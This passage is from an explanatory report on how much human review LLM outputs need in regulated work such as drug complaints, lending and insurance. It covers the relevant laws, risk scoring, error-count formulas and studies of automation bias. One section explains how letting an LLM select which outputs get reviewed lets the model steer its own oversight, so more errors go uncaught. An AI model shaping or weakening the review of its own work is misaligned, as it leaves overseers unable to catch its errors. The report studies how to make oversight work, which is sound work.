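Alert-triggered intervention resembles review by exception, since a person acts when the system raises an alarm. Retrospective review is closest to after-the-fact monitoring, and could presumably cover all outputs or a sample. The draft has no separate category for full review before an output takes effect, but it does have a clause on technically preventing unreviewed outputs in remote biometric identification. This fits Article 14, which requires review of every output only for that use.

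The draft also covers cases where a person could not react in time, and overseers with too much to do. It would require functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. One clause covers awareness of automation bias, and another covers testing for it.

The separate clause matters because Article 14 mentions only awareness. A company could satisfy the article's wording with a training slide on automation bias and signatures from everyone who saw it. Langer and colleagues warn that such checklists cost little but may certify oversight that does not work. The alternative is to test whether overseers catch the system's errors and correct them properly while monitoring it for a set period. This requires specialists and money, and the result may not apply to another setting or a later version of the system.

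Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper reports no experiment, but the objection to checklists follows from the wording of the law. Reviewers who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it, and only a test can show whether they resist it.

### The right to a human decision

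Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example. The right applies regardless of how accurate the model is.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, including the health data that insurers use.

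How much human work the law requires depends on whether an exception applies. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applications in a year, and 100 of those applicants ask for a human to intervene. The lender must review those 100 cases if the contract exception applies, but a person has to take part in all 10,000 decisions if no exception does. The legal minimum can therefore be much less than full review, but the lender cannot reduce it by improving the model.

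"Necessary" is a demanding test. In joint guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. In November 2025, the Commission proposed relaxing the test so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

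Under the same guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the output with no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated, even if someone clicks "approve".

#### When a score is the decision

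The EU's Court of Justice went further in *SCHUFA Holding*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it supplied information while the bank made the decision.

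The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and could not explain it.

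The judgment doesn't give a percentage for "strongly", and it concerns a score that passed from one company to another. A company that produces and uses a score internally faces the slightly different question of whether its own staff have a real influence on the outcome. The reasoning is still a warning to anyone who puts an LLM early in a process. In the recruitment system that Punzi and colleagues describe, the LLM's scores determine the shortlist and a recruiter makes the final choice. If no recruiter opens the file of the applicant in 200th place, the score has decided that application, however carefully the recruiter reads the top ten.

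A company can use its own records to check whether reviewers are rubber-stamping the model's recommendations. If reviewers depart from the recommendation in two cases out of 10,000, they may be rubber-stamping it, or the model may be very good. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as notes that show what the reviewers looked at.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK now lets organisations fully automate most significant decisions that do not use sensitive data, which it previously generally banned, with exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Much tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as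 health records.

The new law also defines a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When assessing this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, described meaningful involvement under the earlier law in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. Reviewers should actively check a recommendation and not apply it as a matter of routine. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They should also weigh it against all available input data and other relevant factors, which an employee who sees only the LLM's summary of a file could not do.

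A UK lender can therefore either involve a capable person in each decision or automate the decision and give applicants a way to reach a person afterwards. If the reviewer merely clicks through, the lender pays for a reviewer but still has the legal duties that come with automated decisions.

### Banks and health insurers in the United States

US bank supervisors have traditionally focused on the model rather than the individual decision. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance calling for validation, continued monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people with the independence to question the model and the influence to get it changed. The guidance did not call for a person to review every output. It is a reliability rule, and the scrutiny it calls for depends on how much harm the model could do.

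In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI. Banks that use an LLM to assess loans therefore have no model-risk guidance written for that use. They must still operate safely and soundly, and they can choose to apply the same methods of validation and challenge to an LLM.

Federal law does not give a refused borrower a general right to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. An LLM can write a convincing reason that played no part in the result, so a lender that relies on an LLM needs some way to establish the real reason, though the law does not say that a person must do this.

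Several states have a much firmer rule for health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Since January 2025, California has barred AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, and they must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances as well as the requesting doctor's recommendation.

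Texas has barred automated systems from making such adverse decisions, wholly or partly, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

These laws treat the two errors differently. If software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money, but if it wrongly refuses one, a patient may go without care. An insurer can therefore let software approve routine requests and send all the others to clinicians. This routing depends only on whether the proposed decision is an approval or a denial, not on the model's confidence as in ordinary review by exception, so a technical control can reliably stop every proposed denial.

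That control determines which cases reach the clinician, but it cannot replace the clinician's judgement. In California, a clinician would still have to make each denial even if the insurer showed that its LLM agrees with specialists 99.9% of the time.

### The minimum for each decision

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except that the status of draft *Annex 22* is as of 4 November.

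| Decision | Rule | Status | What the person must do | Can technical controls replace the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical GMP decision, Europe | Draft *Annex 22* | Draft; final text expected in early 2027 | Decide without an LLM | Not under the draft; the final text may differ |
| Non-critical GMP work, Europe | Draft *Annex 22* | Draft | Take responsibility for the suitability of the LLM's output | For some of the checking, but not the responsibility |
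| Approval of drug specifications and procedures, US | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | In force | Approve or reject them, as the quality unit | No |
| Credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, EU | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Oversee the system, with the competence and authority to override it | They can reduce the oversight but not remove it |
| Remote biometric identification, EU | AI Act, Article 14(5) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Verify each match separately, by two people, unless a legal exception applies | No |
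| Significant decision about a person, EU | GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Take a meaningful part in the decision or, under the contract and consent exceptions, intervene on request | No |
| Significant decision about a person, UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | Intervene on request; tighter limits apply to sensitive data | Usually for the first decision, but not for the intervention |
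| Consumer loan, US | Federal model-risk guidance; Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Guidance revised in April 2026, without generative AI; Act in force | No general federal duty to review each decision; the lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal | Yes, as far as these federal rules go |
| Denial of care as not medically necessary, US | State laws in California, Texas and Arizona | In force | Make the denial (California) or individually review it (Arizona); Texas bars automated denials | Not for denials; software may approve |

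## Matching the amount of review to the risk

Where the law does not set the amount of human review, a company has to choose it. Regulators expect the choice to depend on the risk, so the company first assesses what could go wrong and then decides which outputs people will check. It has to assess each use separately, because the same LLM may classify complaints, draft replies to patients and suggest titles for records, and a mistake does very different damage in each case.

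### Severity, probability and detectability

Drug makers already have a common method for rating risks. ICH, an international council in which regulators and the drug industry write joint guidelines, approved its guideline on risk management in 2005 and revised it in 2023. EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Some methods also consider detectability, the ability to discover a hazard.

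In the complaint system, the most worrying failure is a "low" rating on a report of the wrong tablet. Its severity is high because patients may keep taking the wrong drug. Its probability depends on how often such reports arrive and how often the model wrongly rates them "low". Its detectability is poor without review because an incorrect "low" looks the same as a correct one.

Human review makes errors easier to detect but doesn't reduce the number the model makes. According to the guideline, detection also lowers the probability of harm. A company should therefore avoid counting the benefit of review twice, once as better detectability and again as lower probability.

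The guideline includes failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which gives each possible failure a relative score so that a company can rank the failures. Companies commonly calculate the score by multiplying ratings for severity, probability and detectability, which can mislead. On scales from 1 to 5, a rare failure that could kill someone might score 15 (5 × 1 × 3), the same as a common spelling mistake (1 × 5 × 3). It is safer to sort uses of an LLM by severity first, then compare those of similar severity on the other two ratings.

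Under the guideline, a company's effort to manage a risk should be proportionate to the risk, and its assessment should be more formal when the subject is uncertain, important or complex. An untested LLM adds uncertainty even in a modest use. The guideline also allows less checking in some cases, such as reduced testing "under conditions of proven control". Once a company has assessed a use, it can write the required level of review into a procedure so that staff don't need a new assessment for every complaint.

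The guideline doesn't specify which score calls for full review. It also doesn't let a company use a risk assessment to justify something the rules forbid, so legal minimums still apply.

### How much the decision depends on the model

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes a method designed for AI. It covers models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including decisions that companies make to comply with GMP. It has seven steps:

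1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will consider.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

Model risk depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be, regardless of how the company uses the model.

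The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In a clinical trial, a model alone decides which participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In a factory, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer also measures a representative sample from each batch before release. A wrong decision would be serious, but the separate measurement makes the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

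Checking a sample of complaint ratings may not lower a drug maker's risk as much as checking a sample of vials does. Vials in a batch come off the same filling line, so a badly adjusted pump would probably affect many of them, and a sample could reveal the fault before the company ships any. A wrong complaint rating may have no such common cause. Finding one in a sample protects that patient, but the next wrong rating may be outside the sample.

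Human review reduces a model's influence only if the reviewer contributes other evidence, for example by reading the complaint and judging its severity instead of reading only the model's rationale. When a person is part of the process, the FDA recommends testing the performance of the person and the model together.

If the model isn't credible enough at step 7, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. Human review of every output can serve as the other evidence, but the FDA doesn't say what share of outputs people should check at each level of risk.

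The text still appears to be a draft. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as awaiting finalisation, and Drapeau called it a draft in August 2026. More guidance may follow. In July, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre had added a guideline on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing to its agenda for the year, though the agenda is not binding.

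European and American regulators may not end up using the same terms. The FDA adapted its two factors from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. Early EMA drafts on process models referred to the same standard, but EMA later dropped the standard's terminology, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a position paper from the international drug makers' federation (IFPMA). The federation wants regulators to base a shared framework for AI in manufacturing on the ICH guideline.

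### Reversibility, volume and time

A company also needs to consider whether it can undo a mistake, how many outputs the system produces, and how soon a wrong one could do harm.

An employee can correct a recorded severity class in seconds, but nobody can undo the two weeks in which a patient took the wrong tablets. The company should therefore ask whether it can reverse the effect of an error, and whether anyone would discover the error in time.

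The number of cases determines how many errors a given error rate produces and how quickly reviewers can deal with them. At 14 minutes per review, one person can check about 30 complaints in a seven-hour day. If a faulty batch led to 300 extra complaints, the same reviewer would need two working weeks to check them.

Such a delay could harm patients. To limit it, the company can let every "high" rating take effect at once, since a wrong one only wastes some of an investigator's time. It can then hold only the lower ratings for review, because a rating that is wrongly low could leave a patient in danger. For the same reason, those reviews need a short deadline.

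The table shows how a drug maker might rate five uses of an LLM that it has already tested. The ratings are illustrative, and the law may require more.

| Use | Worst likely error | Can the company undo the effect in time? | Starting level of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity class of a complaint | A report of the wrong tablet goes into the slow queue | Not reliably | Full review |
| Reply to a patient | Wrong advice about continuing to take the drug | Not reliably, once sent | Full review |
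| Batch number copied from an email | The complaint goes into the wrong batch's file | Usually, if someone finds the error | Software check against company records, with a person reviewing mismatches and a random sample |
| Monthly summary of complaints | Managers overlook a growing problem | Perhaps a month late | Full review, which is cheap for 12 summaries a year |
| Title of an internal record | The title is clumsy | Yes | None |

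### Counting escaped errors

Labels such as "high" and "medium" do not show how much protection a change in review would add or remove. A simple formula does:

**Escaped errors = N × p × (1 − s × d)**

If N is the number of outputs and p is the error rate, then N × p outputs are wrong. A share s of those errors falls in the reviewed set, and reviewers notice a share d of the errors in that set, called the detection rate. Reviewers therefore catch a share s × d of all the errors, and the rest escape.

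In the running example, the model makes 300 errors in 10,000 complaints, and reviewers notice 70% of the errors they see. Suppose the company can also identify 2,000 complaints that contain 80% of the errors, perhaps because the model does badly on certain products.

| Review | Complaints reviewed | Share of errors in the reviewed set (s) | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 300 |
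| Random 20% | 2,000 | 20% | 42 | 258 |
| Targeted 20% | 2,000 | 80% | 168 | 132 |
| Full | 10,000 | 100% | 210 | 90 |

Targeted review catches four times as many errors as random review for the same amount of work. Full review catches 42 more errors than targeted review but takes five times the work.

Changing which complaints are reviewed cannot bring the number of escaped errors below 90 unless the model makes fewer errors or the reviewers notice more of them. If reviewers had more time for each of the 2,000 targeted complaints and caught 90% of the errors among them, 84 errors would escape, fewer than under full review at 70%. Whether extra time would help that much would have to be measured. The next section covers the evidence on detection rates.

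The company also has to measure p on its own task. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, had an older model, GPT-4o mini, extract information from simulated workers' compensation claims. They compared the results for 100 claims with labels they had agreed on themselves. From the same text, the model got the category of body part wrong in 9% of the claims and the cause of injury wrong in 17%. The sample was also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 9% figure runs from about 5% to 16%.

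Differences of this size can matter more than the level of review. If the complaint model had an error rate of 17%, full review would leave 510 escaped errors. With an error rate of 3%, there would be 300 even without review.

### When a review is worth its cost

The formula counts every error equally, although some do far more harm than others. To take harm into account, a company can compare the cost of checking an output with the harm that the check is likely to prevent. The check prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability p × d. On cost alone, a review is worthwhile when:

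**p × d × harm > cost of the review**

Suppose a review takes 14 minutes and costs 10 euros, or about 43 euros an hour. If 3% of decisions contain an error and reviewers detect 70% of those errors, one review in about 48 catches an error. The company then spends about 476 euros for each error it catches, so full review is worth the money if the average error would cause more than 476 euros of harm.

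But an average can hide large differences between cases. In the targeted fifth of the complaints, 240 of the 2,000 ratings are wrong, an error rate of 12%, and the threshold is only about 119 euros. In the other 8,000, the error rate is 0.75% and the threshold is about 1,905 euros. If an error does 1,000 euros of harm on average in both groups, reviewing those 8,000 complaints would cost 80,000 euros and prevent 42,000 euros of harm, even though the overall threshold of 476 euros would point to reviewing everything.

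A company cannot apply the rule until it has measured p.

Regulators do not accept money as the only measure. The ICH guideline mentions benefit-cost analysis as one way to decide how far to control a risk, and it lists resources among the things a company should balance. However, EMA's text puts protecting the patient first and says that companies should not use limited resources to justify a less formal risk assessment. This applies to the assessment and not directly to the number of outputs reviewed, but it means that a company can't use a staff shortage as a reason for not finding out what the risk is.

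This caution is reasonable because the company pays for the review while the patient suffers the harm, so a company that considers only its own losses will review too little. The harm is also very hard to estimate. Suppose the company values a death at 5 million euros. If one wrong rating in 1,000 leads to a death, the average harm per wrong rating is 5,000 euros and every complaint is worth reviewing. If one in 20,000 does, the average is 250 euros, and under the rule the company would review only the targeted fifth. A company with 300 errors a year and no known deaths cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth.

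Within the legal minimums, the cost rule is most useful for deciding where to assign reviewers first. It is much weaker as evidence that a company can safely leave serious cases unchecked.

### A three-tier scheme for AI-written code

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a way to sort work by risk in regulated firms, mainly banks, where AI agents write software. In Kang's view, reviewing all of the code would use up the time that the agents save, while reviewing none of it would leave a bank with no evidence of human oversight to show its regulator. The scheme sorts each task by four criteria:

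- **regulatory impact:** whether the code affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, such as approving loans;
- **customer proximity:** whether the code affects customers directly, indirectly or not at all;
- **reversibility:** whether the firm can roll the change back without harming customers;
- **data sensitivity:** whether the task involves personal, business or public data.

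These criteria determine how much a person does.

| Tier | Typical work | What the person does | Estimated share of tasks | Estimated speed, compared with no oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving a loan | Approves the approach before the agent writes the code, and approves the release | 5–15% | 45–65% |
| 2 | Updating a mobile banking screen | Approves the release | 15–25% | 80–90% |
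| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | Steps in if monitoring finds a problem | 60–80% | 95–100% |

Kang estimates that a firm using the scheme would keep 84% to 97% of the speed it would have without oversight, with a central estimate of 91%. None of these shares or speeds was measured. Kang had no data from a firm using the scheme and calls the figures "analytical approximations". Proposals in this field often lack real-world testing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to put responsible-AI principles into practice and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

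The overall estimate is also somewhat too high, even if the inputs are right. Kang weights the three speeds by each tier's share of tasks, but slow tasks take up more than their share of the time. If the tasks are of similar size, adding up the time for each task gives an overall speed of 78% to 96%, with a central estimate of 88%.

The order of the sorting rules is a more serious problem. Kang intends a task to go to Tier 1 when its classification is uncertain, but in the published procedure, the rule that sends customer-facing code to Tier 2 comes before the check for uncertainty. If the system can't determine whether customer-facing code affects a regulated function, the code goes to Tier 2, while an internal task with the same uncertainty goes to Tier 1. A firm that adopts the scheme should check for uncertainty first.

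Kang would let a firm consider moving a type of work to a lighter tier after 20 consecutive releases without a problem, if there have been no anomalies, reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of changes, and the compliance function agrees. Twenty is a small sample, so a type of work with a true failure rate of almost 14% would still have a 5% chance of producing 20 clean releases in a row.

Sorting work by risk before anyone does it still makes sense for code, because the bank knows before an agent changes a program whether that program approves loans. Complaints are harder to sort in advance, because they all go through the same process and their severity depends on what the patient has written.

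### Problems with sorting cases by risk

A drug company can't reserve human review for severe complaints if it needs the review to learn which ones are severe. For example, a patient might write that this month's tablets look different. The manufacturer may have changed the coating, or the pack may contain the wrong drug. Someone has to read the complaint, and perhaps phone the patient, to find out.

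The company can instead treat every complaint as potentially severe, which leads back to full review. Alternatively, it can sort complaints by facts that do not depend on the model's reading, such as whether the product is an injection or whether the patient ticked a box to report an injury. These criteria are crude, but the company can test them on past complaints.

Letting the LLM choose the complaints for review is riskier, because the model controls its own oversight. If it misreads a report of the wrong tablet as a question about packaging, it may rate the report "low" and also leave it out of the review. Reviewers would then see a smaller share of the errors. If the fifth that the model selects contains only 10% of the errors, 279 errors get past review, more than if the complaints were chosen at random.

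Kang avoids part of this problem by using fixed rules to sort the work and by not letting an agent approve the release of its own code. But Kang acknowledges the rules can fail when they use wrong information that the system is confident in. Fixed rules also give little protection if an LLM fills in the fields they depend on.

A random check of the complaints that nobody would otherwise review can show whether the sorting works. Suppose reviewers check 400 of the 8,000 complaints outside the targeted fifth. If that fifth contains 80% of the errors, the 400 should include about three errors, and reviewers should find about two. If the sorting is no better than chance, the 400 should include about 12, and reviewers should find about eight. At 10 euros each, the 400 reviews cost 4,000 euros, which is cheap compared with relying on sorting that doesn't work.

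The cost rule can also miss a large harm made up of many small errors. If a bank uses an LLM to assign fees to 2 million transactions a year, 3% of the fees are wrong, and each error costs a customer 5 euros, customers lose 300,000 euros a year. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, a 10-euro review of one transaction would prevent about 10 cents of harm on average, so it fails the cost rule however many transactions there are.

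The bank should still reduce the errors, but not by reviewing every fee. If a 50,000-euro improvement to the software halved the error rate, it would save customers 150,000 euros a year. At a firm with 10,000 transactions, the same improvement would save customers only 750 euros. High volume is a strong reason to invest in a better model or in technical controls, whose cost does not rise with every output.

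Small errors can also hide a larger problem. If 50 patients report crumbling tablets and the model files half the reports under damaged packaging, each mistake looks trivial, but together they may hide a fault in the tablet press. To find such patterns, the company has to compare results by product, site and month, as Bhandari did with the deviation ratings. A lender should likewise compare results across groups of applicants, because an error that does little harm to each person is more serious if it mostly affects one group.

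## Running a full review and measuring what reviewers catch

In the running example, careful reviewers catch 70% of the model's errors, but that figure is made up. Measured detection rates range from under 5% to over 95%, depending on the task, the error and the working conditions, so a company that relies on full review has to measure its own rate instead of using one measured elsewhere.

### Experiments on people checking AI output

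*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

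| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not apply directly to practice, because a product that was wrong 12 times in 40 is very unlikely to reach a hospital.

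*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

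These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered physicians' accuracy on the other three by almost 30 percentage points, though they still got about 62% of them right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, also found that people were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

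In these studies, people made decisions with AI advice. *EduPanel* (2026) is closer to a review because its experts judged the output itself. An LLM system had rated teaching videos, and the researchers planted errors among its ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so noticing an error and acting on it should be measured separately.

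If the drug maker's reviewers performed like these experts, they would catch 132 of the 300 wrong complaint ratings but also object to 10% of the correct ones, or 970 of 9,700. If they then changed every rating they objected to, the company would end up with 1,138 wrong ratings, almost four times as many as the model produced alone. Even if reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ratings, review adds more errors than it removes once they wrongly change more than about 2% of the correct ones. A company therefore has to measure false alarms as well as detection.

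Review works much better in some settings. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check these notes have two advantages that reviewers of complaint ratings lack: they were usually in the room, and a misheard word often makes no sense on the page.

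Reviewers also differ in how often they correct AI output. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed UK general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI to write up consultations. Of these, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Almost half reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, not counting any errors they missed.

### Inspecting injections by eye

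Drug makers have been measuring how well human inspectors detect defects for decades, in another kind of full review. European and US standards require them to inspect every container in a batch of an injectable drug, because a stray particle can harm a patient. Many still do this by eye, holding each vial up to a light. USP's *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*, a guidance chapter from the US body that sets quality standards for medicines, describes inspection as a probabilistic process in which the chance of detection depends on the product and the particle.

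Researchers have measured that chance by putting particles of known size into containers. An article from USP gives a detection probability below 5% for particles smaller than 50 micrometres, 70% for those between 50 and 100, and more than 95% for most particles above 200. In Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine*, John Shabushnig, an inspection specialist then at Pfizer, gave lower figures for a 10-millilitre vial of clear solution, with a probability slightly above zero for a 50-micrometre particle and 40% for a 100-micrometre one. These differences give each company a reason to test its own inspectors on its own product.

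Julius Knapp developed the usual way to measure what inspectors catch. Inspectors examine every container in a test set many times without knowing which ones are defective. The share of inspections in which they reject a container gives its rejection probability. Containers rejected at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone", and those rejected less often fall into a grey zone or count as good. A company can then compare a new inspector or a machine with skilled inspectors on the reject-zone containers.

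*The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals* explains that raising the probability of detecting defects also raises the number of good containers that inspectors reject. Such false alarms can be more serious in a review of LLM output. Rejecting a good vial wastes the vial, but a reviewer who wrongly moves a complaint from "high" to "low" could endanger a patient.

The analogy is imperfect because severity ratings aren't measured in micrometres and experts may disagree about the right answer. But larger errors were also detected more often in *EduPanel*, so a single overall detection rate can mislead. Reviewers who catch 70% of all errors might catch nearly every "low" rating that should be "high" but few "low" ratings that should be "moderate", or they might catch crude mistakes but often miss a report of the wrong tablet. The company should measure detection of the dangerous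 types of error separately.

### Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concluded that the vast majority of research contradicts this. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

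Part of the problem is that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to judge its predictions.

Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making poor systems look safe and shifting blame to frontline staff. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose the system bore more of the responsibility.

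This is a serious challenge to full review of an untested LLM. If reviewers catch little, requiring someone to check everything lets a company use a model that it would otherwise have to test or reject. Green proposes a stricter approach than full review for an untrustworthy algorithm. People should make the decision, using the algorithm only where rigorous research shows that it helps, and not at all if the decision needs much individual discretion.

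Green's evidence comes largely from predictions whose answers a judge cannot look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Checking a severity rating should be easier because the reviewer can read the complaint behind it, although the radiologists also had the evidence in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions.

A second reply is that reviewers' performance varies and can improve. Green reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and treats how much improved oversight could achieve as an open empirical question. Langer and colleagues propose answering such questions with experiments that compare oversight designs. A company could use these experiments to find out whether its own oversight works, but they would not justify a policy that merely assumes it does.

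Simulations may also exaggerate how readily professionals defer to AI in their ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in areas such as diagnosis and treatment, so the physicians do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But review exists to catch errors, and the comparison does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

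Green would keep people in decisions but require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. Public approval has no obvious counterpart inside a drug company, but the quality unit could demand similar evidence. It could refuse to approve an LLM subsystem until the developers show how many errors the reviewers catch and how the reviewed output compares with classification by hand. If the reviewed output is worse, Green is right and the company should leave the model out.

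### Why reviewers miss errors

Seeing a system's decision first appears to influence reviewers a great deal. A reviewer who sees "low" before reading the complaint tends to look for reasons why it is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

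A reviewer who rarely sees an error has little reason to stay alert. At 30 complaints a day and an error rate of 3%, a reviewer meets about one wrong rating a day. At 0.3%, the reviewer meets one about every 11 working days. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites clinical summaries in which an LLM invented something in 1.47% of cases and left something out in 3.45%. It argues that such rates are low enough for people reviewing case by case to miss the errors, but does not show this by experiment. In the experiments on radiologists and physicians, 30% to 50% of the advice was deliberately wrong. If rarity does dull attention, people in routine work will catch a smaller share of errors than people in those experiments did.

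The evidence that fluent text misleads readers is weaker than often assumed. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluency increases automation bias among clinicians, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

The registry entry for the trial with 44 physicians, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints, fatigue and incentives to work quickly among the factors that worsen automation bias. The trial gave everyone the same 75 minutes, so it could not measure the effect of these factors.

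Some errors are also harder to check for than others. People defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Omissions are a particular problem because nothing on the page looks wrong. A summary containing only true statements can still reverse a complaint's meaning by leaving out the sentence in which the patient mentions a different tablet.

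Reviewers may also lose the skill that review depends on. An employee who used to classify complaints and now approves ratings gets less practice at judging severity. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" and cite several studies of skill loss among people who use AI for long periods. A new employee who has only approved ratings may never acquire the skill.

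### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of the errors would together miss 9% if their mistakes were unrelated. In the running example, they would miss 27 errors a year instead of 90. The real number is likely to be higher than 27, because an error that one person misses is often hard for the next person too.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the arithmetic for a program that introduces a flaw and a checker that misses it. The same formula works for two reviewers:

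**Share of errors both miss = m₁ × m₂ + covariance**

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two reviewers' average miss rates. The covariance measures how much they tend to miss the same errors, and it is zero if their misses are unrelated.

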